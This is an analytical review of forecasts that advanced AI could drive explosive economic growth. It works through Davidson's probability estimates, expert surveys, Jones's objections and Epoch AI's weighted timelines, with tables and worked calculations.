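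The result also depends on α staying constant. If machines could do all the work, α would be 1. Capital would then grow at s·A − δ, where s is the share of output invested and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Output would grow at a + s·A − δ, a rate that keeps rising as long as technology improves. A forecaster who uses the standard model with α at 0.4 until 2100 therefore assumes that AI will not replace labour.

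In at least one theory, steady growth sustains itself. *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020), by the economist Pietro Peretto, describes an economy where the returns to research are high enough to make growth accelerate, but they also attract new firms. These firms spread research spending more thinly, and just enough of them enter the market to keep growth constant. Davidson suspects that the model still needs one parameter to have an exact value. Peretto confirmed to him that growth would not be steady if firms' fixed costs rose with technology to the power 0.9 instead of in proportion to it. The model also oddly implies that banning new firms could send output to infinity. Davidson still accepts that a similar pressure, or a mechanism economists haven't found, could be keeping growth steady, and he gives a probability of about 25% that income at the frontier will grow by about 2% a year until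 2100.

### What the experts answered

Experts can consider causes that the equations omit. *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compares a low-frequency model with a survey of experts nominated by a panel of peers. The experts gave percentiles for the average annual growth of income per person up to 2100. Their combined answers have a mean of 2.1% and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

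Christensen and colleagues pointed out that this spread was wider than climate studies had assumed. Over the 90 years from 2010, incomes would multiply by 2.4 if growth were one standard deviation below the mean, and by 17 if it were one standard deviation above. But every expert thought it at least 90% likely that average annual growth would stay below 5%.

Davidson points out that those answers, taken strictly, are consistent with each expert giving explosive growth a probability of up to about 9%. The near-zero figure comes from fitting a normal curve to the percentiles. The curve matches them well, but its tails are so thin that an average of 30%, about 25 standard deviations above the mean, has a probability below one in 10^130, a figure no expert gave. Davidson thinks it unlikely that the experts meant 9%, and this seems right, but the survey can't show what probability they had in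 mind.

A century-long average of 30% is also the wrong test, because explosive growth could start late. If income per person grew by 2% a year from 2010 to 2080 and by 30% a year for the next twenty years, the average for the whole period would be 7.6%. On the normal curve, the chance of an average that high is roughly one in four million. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has fatter tails, can fit the same 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. On that curve the chance is about 0.4%, more than ten thousand times higher. The experts were not asked about this outcome.

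If the 30% growth began in 2090, average growth would be 4.8%, which is inside the range that every expert considered 90% likely. So even the 9% ceiling does not rule out explosive growth in the last years of the century.

Davidson has three reservations about the survey. Hardly anyone specialises in long-run forecasting, and the respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it. They saw growth data for 1900 to 2000 and answered a warm-up question about recent American growth, but they were given no information about the longer-run acceleration of growth or about AI. They also had no opportunity to comment on outcomes they thought less than 10% likely.

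These are good reasons to distrust the thin tail, but they do much less to reconcile the experts' answers with a high probability of explosive growth. An expert who gave a 30% chance to explosive growth by 2080 would have had a 90th percentile far above 5%, and none of them did. The experts presumably knew about the industrial revolution without being prompted, and they could also allow for politics, ageing and slow adoption of new technology, which the hyperbolic models leave out.

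### Choosing a tail

A forecaster who gives weight to status-quo growth still has to decide how likely an explosion is under it. The table shows three choices of that probability for the period to 2100. The waiting time is what each choice implies if the chance is the same every year. The last column shows the probability after the forecaster sees evidence that is 20 times more likely if an explosion is coming than if it isn't.

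| Tail probability | Average wait for an explosion | Points added to a headline at a weight of 0.3 | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Infinite | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | About 7,400 years | 0.3 | 17% |
| 5% | About 1,400 years | 1.5 | 51% |

If the chance of another step in growth is constant per year, the two past steps imply a probability of explosive growth of about 1%. A probability of 5% requires some reason to think that this century is unusual, and AI is the obvious candidate. A probability of exactly zero is hard to defend because no evidence could raise it. A forecaster who held to it would have to attribute even 20% growth in 2060 to chance.

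The choice among the three tails makes little difference to a headline probability, because weight on this family lowers that probability by nearly the same amount in each case. It matters far more to someone who relies on status-quo growth alone and wants to know how quickly to change their mind.

### Asking economists about AI

Newer projections consider AI, mostly as a modest addition to normal growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Penn Wharton Budget Model estimate of less than 0.04 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year in the long run, and an OECD estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year over a decade in the countries most exposed to AI. Adding even 1.3 points to current world growth would give about 4.4% a year.

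Their own survey, funded by Open Philanthropy, comes closest to repeating the 2018 exercise with AI included. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026, with a final sample of 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and several hundred members of the public. They forecast average growth in the United States, not the world, for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They also forecast growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, costs no more and is at least as reliable.

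| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, median forecast | Median if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI industry and policy | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Their median forecast rose by one point when they were given a description of very capable AI and told to assume it. This weakens Davidson's suggestion that the earlier experts might have answered differently with a prompt about AI. But he also had in mind the long acceleration of growth before 1900, and the historical growth data in Karger and colleagues' charts begin around 1980. Karger and colleagues concede that displaying recent data so prominently may have anchored the answers.

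The economists' other forecasts help explain the low figure. Their median forecast is that, if AI progress is rapid, 55% of American adults will still be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now. They evidently don't expect machines to have replaced most workers two decades after AI overtakes people at most tasks, so their forecasts are not estimates of what would happen if machines did. They most often cited slow adoption, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Slow adoption is a strong argument against explosive growth by 2050, but a weaker one for 2100, the date used in most of the published probabilities.

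Karger and colleagues also measured the sources of disagreement among the economists. Different views about the effects of a given level of AI progress account for about 19% of the total variance in the forecasts of growth in 2045–2049, while different views about the pace of AI progress account for 0.3%. Most of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. The economists therefore disagree mainly about the conditional explosion probability and much less about the AI-arrival probability. Some of this disagreement may be only apparent, since two people can picture quite different machines when they read the same description of rapid progress.

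The new survey is only slightly more informative than the old one about the size of the tail. Karger and colleagues again asked for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and fitted normal curves to them. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 90th percentile is 3.5 points above the median and the 10th is 2.5 points below it, a skew towards high growth that a normal curve can't reproduce because it is symmetrical. They also capped the combined distributions at 10% growth, although some experts forecast growth well above that.

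The combined forecast still roughly limits how much the rapid AI progress scenario can add to economists' probability of explosive growth. Its 90th percentile for economists in that scenario is 8.43%, so they give less than a 10% chance to growth above 10% in 2045–2049. Multiplied by the scenario's 14% probability, this adds less than 1.4 percentage points to their overall probability of 10% growth, and only part of that would apply to 30% growth.

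## Davidson's overall estimate for Open Philanthropy

The economists who answered the 2025–26 survey gave explosive growth a very low probability. Davidson, starting from growth models that economists themselves use, puts its probability by 2100 at more than 10% in the main text of his 2021 report and at about 30% in an appendix. Almost all of the 30% comes from his judgements that there is a 45% chance that AI able to do any remote job exists by 2080, and a 60% chance that growth becomes explosive if it does. The weights he gives to growth models mostly affect what he expects otherwise, in which case he thinks a slowdown is more likely than steady growth.

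### The knife-edge argument

People who expect income per person to keep growing by about 2% a year until 2100 would want a theory that explains why. With a fixed number of researchers, the research equation gives constant growth only if φ is exactly 1. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and Davidson finds one in most models with constant growth.

A 1962 model by the economist Marvin Frankel shows the problem. Output is

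Y = A·K^α·(B·L)^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is labour and B is the productivity of each worker. B rises with capital per worker, as (K/L)^γ. With a fixed workforce, output is then proportional to K^(α+γ(1−α)). Growth is constant only if that exponent is 1, so γ has to be exactly 1.

γ depends on two different effects. Workers produce more when they have more machines, and firms that install machines discover new techniques, which other firms copy. Doubling capital per worker might multiply productivity by 1.9 or 2.1, and nothing in the model explains why it should be 2. The economist Robert Solow remarked that to expect such a coincidence, one has to "believe in the tooth fairy". Robert Lucas's 1988 model, in which people accumulate skills, depends on a similar coincidence, because a person who knows twice as much must learn exactly twice as fast.

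The economist Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models needs some condition of this kind. Davidson doesn't treat the proof as decisive, because there are good reasons to expect some exact values. For example, doubling every factory, worker and plot of land should exactly double output. Feedback could also keep the growth rate steady. In a model by Oded Galor and David Weil, faster growth leads parents to have fewer children, which slows growth again. Davidson doubts that this will work this century, since the United Nations expects fertility to fall anyway.

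The knife-edge argument is much weaker over 80 years than over an infinite future. If the number of researchers is fixed and growth starts at 2%, the research equation gives growth after 80 years of 1.7% if φ is 0.9 and 2.4% if φ is 1.1. Few people would notice the difference from constant growth. At Davidson's value of −2, growth would be 0.3%. So the case against steady growth to 2100 depends more on the evidence that φ is far below 1 than on the knife edge.

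Davidson assigns a 25% probability to steady growth of about 2% until 2100, even if population growth slows. (Earlier in the same appendix, he puts the probability at about 20%.) He keeps it as high as 25% partly because of Peretto's model and partly because he hadn't reviewed every growth model.

### Population growth and the 75% weight

Davidson puts a weight of about 75% on semi-endogenous models, or more precisely on the claim that population growth ultimately explains the steady rise in incomes. These models have a knife-edge condition too, since population must grow exponentially, but this condition has a natural explanation, because the number of births is roughly proportional to the number of people. The models also tolerate some variation in φ. If it moved between −3 and 1, growth would speed up and slow down without exploding or disappearing.

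An obvious objection is that population growth slowed during the 20th century while incomes kept rising at about the same rate. Davidson replies that other sources of growth made up for the slowdown. One was the growing share of workers in research. By one estimate, better education accounts for about 20% of American growth since 1950. By another, more than 20% came from women and minorities entering jobs that had been closed to them. None of these changes can continue indefinitely, so he expects growth to slow when they end.

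Davidson regards the mismatch between population and income as only weak evidence against the theory. That seems fair, but the theory can draw on so many offsetting factors that it would also have fitted a rather different history of incomes. He admits that there is little good evidence for choosing between growth theories, and 75% is a lot of confidence to place in one favored mostly on theoretical grounds.

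### Ignorance and bottlenecks

Davidson gives some unquantified weight to what he calls the ignorance story. On this view, nobody knows why growth rose so much over 10,000 years or why it has been steady since about 1900, so nobody can say with confidence whether it will rise again. People in 1600 could not have described the factories that would later raise growth tenfold, but they would have been wrong to rule out the increase for that reason. This ignorance is also a reason to doubt confident forecasts of explosive growth.

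The ignorance story doesn't produce a probability, so readers have to infer how it affects Davidson's 30% estimate. It appears to lower the estimate because every growth model might fail once machines can replace people, and to raise it slightly because explosive growth might happen without advanced AI.

His doubts about bottlenecks do come with numbers. In the main text Davidson puts less than 50% on a bottleneck preventing 30% growth. The candidates include regulation, the time needed to mine and transport materials, slow physical experiments, and the pace at which people can adjust to change. Against these he sets several signs that fast growth is feasible:

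- China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, and explosive growth would be only about three times as fast.
- People already manage businesses that grow by 30% a year.
- AI workers could run much faster than human ones.
- Some bacteria can double their numbers in ten minutes, so complex systems can physically grow at such rates.

The bacteria example is not much help, since nobody doubts that small organisms can multiply quickly when food is plentiful. His remark that one willing country would be enough is a better argument. If a country with 5% of world output grew by 60% a year and the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would reach 30% within seven years.

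Davidson also considers whether an approaching explosion would already be visible. The economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests on American data up to about 2014, using measures including productivity, wages and capital's share of income. Five pointed away from an explosion. The other two showed movement towards one, but too slow for it to arrive before about 2100. Because of these results, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040 but changed it little for 2050 to 2100. He says he spent very little time on bottlenecks, although his headline probability is quite sensitive to them.

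### The 45% for AI arrival

In the appendix Davidson builds his probability as a tree of questions, beginning with whether a virtual worker will exist by 2080.

Of his three sources, Davidson gives the most weight (0.7) to a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy, who estimated when the computation needed to develop transformative AI would become affordable. Her best guess implies a 70% chance by 2080, and her low and high estimates are 40% and 90%. Davidson uses 50% because he is less convinced than she is by the scenarios in which training takes comparatively little computation, and because he suspects that explosive growth needs more capable AI.

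A 2017 survey of AI researchers gets a weight of 0.15. It implies about 30% or 60% by 2080 depending on how the question was worded, and Davidson takes 45%. The remaining 0.15 goes to his own earlier report, which drew analogies with other technologies that people had tried to develop. Its central estimate is 15% by 2080, with a range from 4% to 30%. The average is

0.7 × 50% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.15 × 15% = 44%,

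which he rounds to 45%. Had he kept Cotra's 70%, the average would have been 58% and his probability of explosive growth about 8 points higher.

### The 60% for an explosion given AI

Davidson next asks whether AI robots that replace all human labour would tend to cause explosive growth if nothing unexpected got in the way. His starting point is the weight of about 80% he gives to idea-based theories, in which deliberate research is the ultimate source of growth. Rival theories attribute growth to accumulating machines or skills. Idea-based theories imply explosive growth for realistic parameter values, and some rival models do too, so he raises his probability of explosive growth to 90%. He then lowers it to 80% because models fitted to an economy of human workers may fail once robots replace them.

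The values that count as realistic depend on what AI automates. If it automates research but not the production of goods, growth accelerates without limit only if φ is above 0, and the American data put it at about −2. If AI automates both, the condition becomes

β/(1−α) > 1−φ,

where α is the combined weight of machines and workers in producing goods and β is their combined weight in research. (This takes technology to raise output in proportion.) Land and natural resources make up the rest. If they have a weight of 0.1 in each, the left side is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and with φ at −2 the right side is 3. The condition would still hold with any weight on land and resources below 0.25. This is a comfortable margin and explains much of Davidson's confidence.

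Davidson thinks automating research alone would probably be enough to cause explosive growth eventually. Working out how to automate a task is itself research, so automated researchers could go on to automate production. He also cites estimates of φ of 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software. If those estimates are right, AI systems could multiply ever faster even though research in the economy as a whole is getting harder.

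The 80% assumes no unanticipated bottleneck. Davidson gives such a bottleneck about 25% here, well inside the "less than 50%" of the main text, and multiplies:

0.80 × 0.75 = 60%.

Davidson says that if he had picked the conditional probability of explosive growth directly, he would have chosen something closer to 75%. With a 45% probability of arrival, that would add nearly 7 percentage points to his overall estimate.

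### The full distribution

Davidson assigns a 2% probability to explosive growth without such AI, but thinks 5% to 10% could also be reasonable. The possible causes he mentions are computer emulations of human brains, radical biotechnology, and something nobody has imagined. Using 10% would raise his overall estimate by about 4 percentage points.

The remaining steps assign probabilities to the futures without an explosion. If the AI never arrives, Davidson assigns a 65% probability to a slowdown and 35% to steady growth. The 65% is his 75% weight on semi-endogenous models minus 10 percentage points for the chance that weaker AI sustains growth. He uses the same split if the AI arrives but has no tendency to cause an explosion. If a bottleneck stops an explosion already under way, he gives an 80% chance that growth has passed 5% by then.

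The last column below shows the result of multiplying these steps together. Davidson's report doesn't include this calculation, but the results are close to his published figures, which add up to 103% because he rounds them.

| Outcome, by growth in GWP per person | Davidson's figure | Product of his steps |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive: above 30% for more than 10 years, starting before 2100 | about 30% | 28% |
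| Large increase: above 5% for more than 20 years, but no explosion | about 8% | 7% |
| Steady: average of 1.5% to 5% | about 25% | 24% |
| Slowdown: average below 1.5% | about 40% | 41% |

His likeliest outcome is a slowdown, which the label of "explosive growth report" tends to hide.

The weight on semi-endogenous models affects the probability of explosive growth only indirectly. If Davidson lowered that weight from 75% to 50% and changed nothing else, the probability of a slowdown would fall from 41% to 25%, the probability of steady growth would rise by the same amount, and the probability of explosive growth would stay at 28%. But a reader who trusts semi-endogenous models less might also trust idea-based theories less. Lowering the starting weight on idea-based theories from 80% to 60%, with the same adjustments afterwards, would reduce the probability of explosive growth to about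 21%.

### More than 10% and about 30%

The figure in the main text is a lower bound. It multiplies a probability of more than 30% that the AI is developed by a probability of more than 1/3 that explosive growth follows. Davidson's central estimates of these probabilities are 45% and 60%, which multiply to 27%. The chance of explosive growth without the AI adds about 1 percentage point, and he rounds the total to 30%, although his blog post, published a week before the report, gives "around 25%".

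Davidson's floor of 1/3 for the conditional probability is lower than his other statements require. He puts the tendency to explode at 80%, so even a 50% chance of a bottleneck would give 40%. A floor of 1/3 implies a bottleneck probability of about 58%.

He considers only the floor robust. On another day, he might give an estimate as low as 15% or as high as 60%. If the probability of the AI arriving stays at 45%, an estimate of 15% requires a conditional probability of about 31%. To reach 60%, he would have to change his mind about when the AI will arrive, because even certainty that it would cause explosive growth would give only 46%.

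The event in the appendix requires more than ten years of 30% growth, enough to multiply income per person by almost 14, so a five-year burst or one very fast year would not count. The event in the main text is easier to meet, so Davidson's probability for it should be somewhat above 28%.

### Other forecasts of AI arrival

The blog post also gives forecasts for 2100 of 80% from Cotra and about 20% from Davidson's historical analogies. The 20% comes from one method, to which Davidson gives little weight, and is not his overall view. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a newer figure: its median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

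The table multiplies each forecast by three conditional explosion probabilities, leaving out explosive growth without AI.

| Forecast of AI arrival | Probability | Explosion if AI arrives: 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's historical analogies, by 2080 | 15% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Davidson's historical analogies, by 2100 | 20% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| Davidson's combined view, by 2080 | 45% | 15% | 23% | 30% |
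| Cotra's best guess, by 2080 | 70% | 23% | 35% | 47% |
| Cotra, by 2100 | 80% | 27% | 40% | 53% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, by 2100 | 80% | 27% | 40% | 53% |

The rows for 2100 are too generous because growth needs time to build up. Davidson chose 2080 because some models need a few decades for enough machines to accumulate, though he suspects the delay would be years rather than decades.

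The definitions are a bigger problem than the dates. Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect, as AI that drives GWP growth to about 20–30% a year. Read literally, her 80% is already a probability of something close to explosive growth, so multiplying it by 1/3 would count the doubt about growth twice. Davidson describes her forecast as one for human-level AI, and anyone who combines it with a conditional probability has to read it that way.

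Davidson's analogies concern programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The 2017 survey asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which includes physical work. The 2026 panel's test requires outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This excludes plumbing, nursing and construction, so using the panel's 80% in Davidson's formula relies heavily on his assumption that capable robots would soon follow.

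If AGI arrives before 2100, the panel's median expert expects it in 2050, which suggests roughly a 40% chance by then. The chance by 2080 must lie between 40% and 80%. With Davidson's 60% chance of explosive growth with AI and 2% chance without it, the overall estimate would be between 25% and 48%.

### Benjamin Jones's objections

Benjamin Jones, an economist who helped build one of Davidson's main models, made the most detailed challenge to the conditional probability in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. He praises the report's balance and declines to give a probability of his own, but calls 30% growth "very unlikely". (Charles Jones, of the research equation, is a different person, though both worked with Philippe Aghion on the 2017 paper that Davidson uses for automation.) If "very unlikely" is taken to mean 5%, for illustration, the chance of a bottleneck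 would have to rise from 25% to nearly 90%, with Davidson's other inputs unchanged.

Jones first disputes Davidson's argument that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and might do so again. Jones replies that the ratio depends on the starting figure. If early growth was 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase was infinite, which would seem to make any future rate plausible. The increase in percentage points is a more dependable measure. It was about 3 points, and growth has never risen by anything close to 30.

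Davidson concedes that the ratio is fragile and says he therefore relies on it less. But he points out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth, since growth had until then risen by only about 0.3 points. He also suggests counting only rates that lasted through several doublings of output. This would exclude zero but might not exclude 0.03%, at which output doubles about every 2,300 years. The precedent is thus a reason not to dismiss 30% growth, but a poor guide to how likely it is. In Davidson's tree, this matters mainly for the 2% for an explosion without AI and for how far to trust the models behind the 80%.

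Jones then argues that 30% growth would raise income about a thousandfold in 25 years (exact compounding gives about 700). American income today is about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so by Jones's reckoning people would have to repeat all of human economic progress ten times in a generation. This comparison measures progress in absolute amounts. In doublings, the measure used in growth models, a hundredfold rise is 6.6 and a thousandfold rise is 10. Davidson's appendix also requires only a little more than ten years of such growth.

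Davidson replies that some people already spend more than $1 million a year, while average output per person in the world is about $10,000. Bringing everyone up to $1 million would be a hundredfold increase, which would take 18 years at about 30% growth a year. He claims that this wouldn't require much new infrastructure, which is hard to believe. Much of what people buy at that level of spending is large houses, well-placed land and other people's time, and eight billion people could not have these without an enormous amount of building.

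Services make a better example. An AI that matched the best human experts could be copied to give everyone as much legal advice, teaching, therapy and medical consultation as they wanted. It could also talk a plumber or factory worker through a difficult job, or direct robots to do it. These gains would need far less construction than new transport systems, though someone would still have to build the computers.

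Jones also doubts that societies would tolerate such rapid change. Moving from horses to aircraft made stables and coachmen obsolete and required airports, supply chains and new skills. Doubling productivity every two and a half years would make equipment and careers worthless at a pace no government has faced, and the people who lost out would try to stop it. Most people already live in countries that have failed to adopt existing technology, where consumption is 5 to 100 times lower than at the frontier.

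Davidson expects human professionals to sign off on work done by AI, and he expects places with lax rules to prosper and others to copy them. This may answer the objection about licences better than the one about equipment. Someone who agrees with Jones here has reason to raise the 25% probability of a bottleneck. Raising it to 50% would lower the headline estimate from 28% to 19%.

Jones puts most emphasis on Baumol's cost disease. When technology makes something cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and economic growth comes to depend on whatever is still hard to improve. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. But farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of per cent, so even a large improvement in farming hardly affects the total. The cost of computing has improved by more than 30% a year,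 but economic growth has not accelerated.

Davidson agrees that partial automation can have this result, but thinks an explosion could happen before the bottleneck slows growth. If care by humans never improves and accounts for 5% of spending, while everything else grows by 35% a year, output grows by about 33%. Once care takes up half of spending, growth falls to 17.5%. The explosion is temporary, and whether it lasts the ten years that the appendix requires depends on how quickly spending shifts to care.

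Davidson argues that people's preference for humans in some jobs wouldn't necessarily prevent explosive growth. If even one group didn't share that preference, its economy could grow explosively and eventually make up most of the world economy. He also doubts that rival states would let their spending on automated industries, including weapons, fall towards zero.

Full automation removes this kind of bottleneck, but Jones has another objection that still applies. More machines don't always yield more of what people want. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster and may cause congestion. Real progress would require inventing a faster form of travel. The objection challenges the 80% as well as the 25%, because in Davidson's models more capital always means more output in every task.

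Waiting for new observations can also delay invention. Researchers need them to choose between theories that fit the same facts, and some take a long time to make. An AI physicist that needed a larger particle collider to test a theory would have to wait for it to be built. How much these delays slow the whole economy depends on how much of the growth comes from such research, and neither Jones nor Davidson estimates it.

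Jones also saw no sign that machine learning was approaching general cognitive ability. That objection would lower the 45% probability of AI arrival, but it has held up less well than the rest of his review.

Another reviewer, the economist Anton Korinek, raised the possibility that a virtual economy of AI systems grows by 30% a year while the human economy it trades with never does. If statisticians counted what the AI systems produce for one another, GWP could grow explosively while human living standards rose much more slowly. If they left it out, the same future would fall into one of the other rows of Davidson's table.

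## Epoch AI's weighted timelines and its review of growth arguments

Davidson chose all the weights behind his 30% himself. Epoch AI, by contrast, used weights from eight of its staff when it combined ten forecasts of transformative AI's arrival date in January 2023. The model-based forecasts together give a 54% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and the judgement-based ones give 88%. Later that year, Epoch AI's Erdil and Besiroglu rated nine arguments against explosive growth. They put the odds of explosive growth this century at "about even", which is hard to reconcile with the 54%.

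### Ten forecasts and eight sets of weights

*Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) sorts the forecasts into five explicit models and five judgements by individuals or groups. Epoch AI staff gave a probability that each model's assumptions and method are essentially accurate, and that the forecaster behind each judgement is well calibrated on this question. Epoch AI scaled each person's answers to add up to 1 within each category, then averaged them across staff.

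| Kind | Forecast | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Cotra's computation model | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Model | Davidson's historical analogies | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Model | Economic phase transitions | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Model | Count of research insights | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Model | Brain emulation | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
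| Model | Combined | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
| Judgement | Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Judgement | Metaculus, a site that pools users' predictions | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Judgement | Cotra's updated personal forecast | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Judgement | Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| Judgement | 2022 survey of AI researchers | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
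| Judgement | Combined | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

The models differ mainly in how much they use the details of current AI. Cotra's model extrapolates the price of computation. Davidson's treats the years of AI research since 1956 as failed attempts and uses them to estimate how likely the next attempts are to succeed. The insight model starts from a guess at the share of necessary discoveries that researchers have already made, and assumes the rest will come at the same steady pace as since 1945. The brain-emulation model gives the highest figure for 2100, but staff gave it almost no weight because recent AI has relied little on emulating brains and the model's projections of computing power have proved inaccurate.

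For the models, Epoch AI used the mixture formula, Σ w·p, because they start from different assumptions. With the rounded figures in the table, the result for 2100 is

0.50 × 78% + 0.28 × 20% + 0.16 × 21% + 0.03 × 15% + 0.03 × 88% = 51%.

The published 54% is slightly higher, presumably because Epoch AI first fitted a smooth curve to each forecast and then averaged the curves.

Epoch AI combined the judgements by taking a weighted geometric mean of their odds, because people who state a judgement have already weighed several models. A probability of 89% means odds of about 8 to 1. For the five forecasts for 2100, this method gives odds of about 7 to 1, or 88%, while a plain average gives 85%. The averaging method therefore explains little of the gap between the two groups. The judgements are also not fully independent, because Cotra derived her personal forecast from her own model and Karnofsky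 drew on several of the models.

The model-based average depends heavily on who supplies the weights. Individual weights on Cotra's model ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. Applying each person's weights to the figures in the table gives a probability of 33% to 69% by 2100, with three of the eight staff members above 60% and the other five below 50%. The published median of 2089 therefore combines weights that imply a median well before 2100 with weights that imply one after 2100.

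Neither 2089 nor 2045 is Epoch AI's own forecast. Wynroe and colleagues point out that the weights measure trust in each forecast and may not match what the staff expected, all things considered. The forecasts also don't account for progress in AI since January 2023.

The ten forecasts do not all concern the same event. Samotsvety's is about a system that can pass for a human under determined questioning, when its human competitor is in the top 5% and can consult experts. Cotra's model defines its AI by its effect on growth, and it supplies 39 of the 51 points in the calculation above. Any double-counting of doubts about growth in her forecast would therefore affect most of the model-based figure.

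### The weight on economic history

Only one of the ten forecasts, the phase-transition model, extrapolates from long-run growth. It builds on Hanson's growth modes, the eras in which the world economy grew at very different rates. It uses the number of times output doubled between past transitions to estimate how many doublings will pass before the next one. Turning this into a date for AI also requires assuming a probability that AI will cause the next transition or follow soon after it.

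Staff gave the model an average weight of 0.16, with individual weights between 0.04 and 0.29. Its probability of 21% by 2100 lowers the weighted average. If the model were removed and its weight redistributed proportionally among the other four, the average for 2100 would rise from 51% to 57%.

Epoch AI left out Roodman's work because he made no explicit forecast of AI. Davidson's rerun of Roodman's model gave a probability of well over 90% for explosive growth by 2100. If the 0.16 weight had gone to that model, treated as a 95% forecast of transformative AI, the average would have been 63%. So two extrapolations of the same economic history, given the same weight, move the result in opposite directions. The result here depends less on how much weight economic history gets than on whether the forecaster sees that history as a smooth acceleration or a few rare steps.

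### Three routes to explosive growth

The timelines review does not estimate AI's effect on the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu examine that question and find three reasons to expect explosive growth from AI that can do most human work. Open Philanthropy supported their work and Davidson commented on it, so it isn't fully independent of his.

They rely most on increasing returns. With the returns to research at 0.32 and the returns to scale on machines and AI workers (β) at 1, the sum is 1.32, comfortably above the 1 that accelerating growth requires. Their appendix also derives how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If researchers do not get in each other's way, the growth rate rises with output to the power

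B = (0.32 + β − 1)/(0.32 + β).

With β at 1, B is 0.24, less than half of Roodman's 0.55, and each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 18%. An economy starting at 3% growth would then take about 124 years to reach 30%, or 280 years with β at 0.8. Meeting the condition guarantees that growth will eventually explode, but explosive growth by 2100 probably requires AI to raise growth quickly at the start. With β at 1, an economy starting at 10% growth would reach 30% in about 27.5 years.

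A fast build-up of AI workers could provide that initial rise. For this argument, Erdil and Besiroglu drop technological progress altogether and use the standard growth model, but let people invest in AI workers as well as machines. Using the size of the American economy in 2019, a labour weight of 0.7 and no wear on equipment, they find long-run growth of

g = 1,262·s·c^(−0.7),

where s is the share of output invested and c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work. A best guess for the human brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²² a year. In 2023 a dollar bought about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year, so c was about $15,000. Growth then reaches 30% if people invest 20% of output, roughly what Western countries have historically saved.

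The result is sensitive to each of these figures. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year, the necessary investment share doubles to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, c is $150,000 and the share rises to 100%. Cheaper chips could offset that tenfold increase in about eight years, because the price of computation has been halving every two and a half years. However, the calculation leaves out robots and ignores the rise in chip prices that such demand would cause. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. They don't strongly endorse the calculation, and it is better evidence that explosive growth is possible at realistic prices than that it is likely.

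The remaining route is a one-off jump in output, large and quick enough to count as explosive growth while it lasts. Suppose that AI takes over all but a fraction f of tasks and does them in unlimited quantity, while people move to the tasks that are left. Output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ),

where ρ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. A negative ρ means that tasks depend on one another, so the human ones hold back the rest. At ρ = −2, which is below the usual estimates for capital and labour and so allows for severe bottlenecks, automating 90% of tasks raises output about 32-fold. Spread evenly, that gives 30% growth if it happens within 13 years. Automating 75% of tasks raises output only eightfold, which has to happen within eight years. (Erdil and Besiroglu treat eightfold as roughly tenfold and allow a decade, but over ten years it would average 23%.)

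This argument depends heavily on the assumption that AI input is unlimited. If AI adds only nine times the human input on each task, full automation can't raise output more than tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this is the shakiest of their three arguments. It mainly shows that explosive growth might still happen if people continue to do some jobs.

### Nine objections and their ratings

Erdil and Besiroglu rate each objection by the chance that it blocks explosive growth. On their scale, "unlikely" means 10% to 33% and "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%.

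| Objection | Rating | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | Unlikely | The gains are too large for lasting global restraint |
| Land, energy or other fixed inputs run short | Unlikely | Current use is far below what is available |
| Automation is slow | Unlikely | The last tasks to be automated add the most output |
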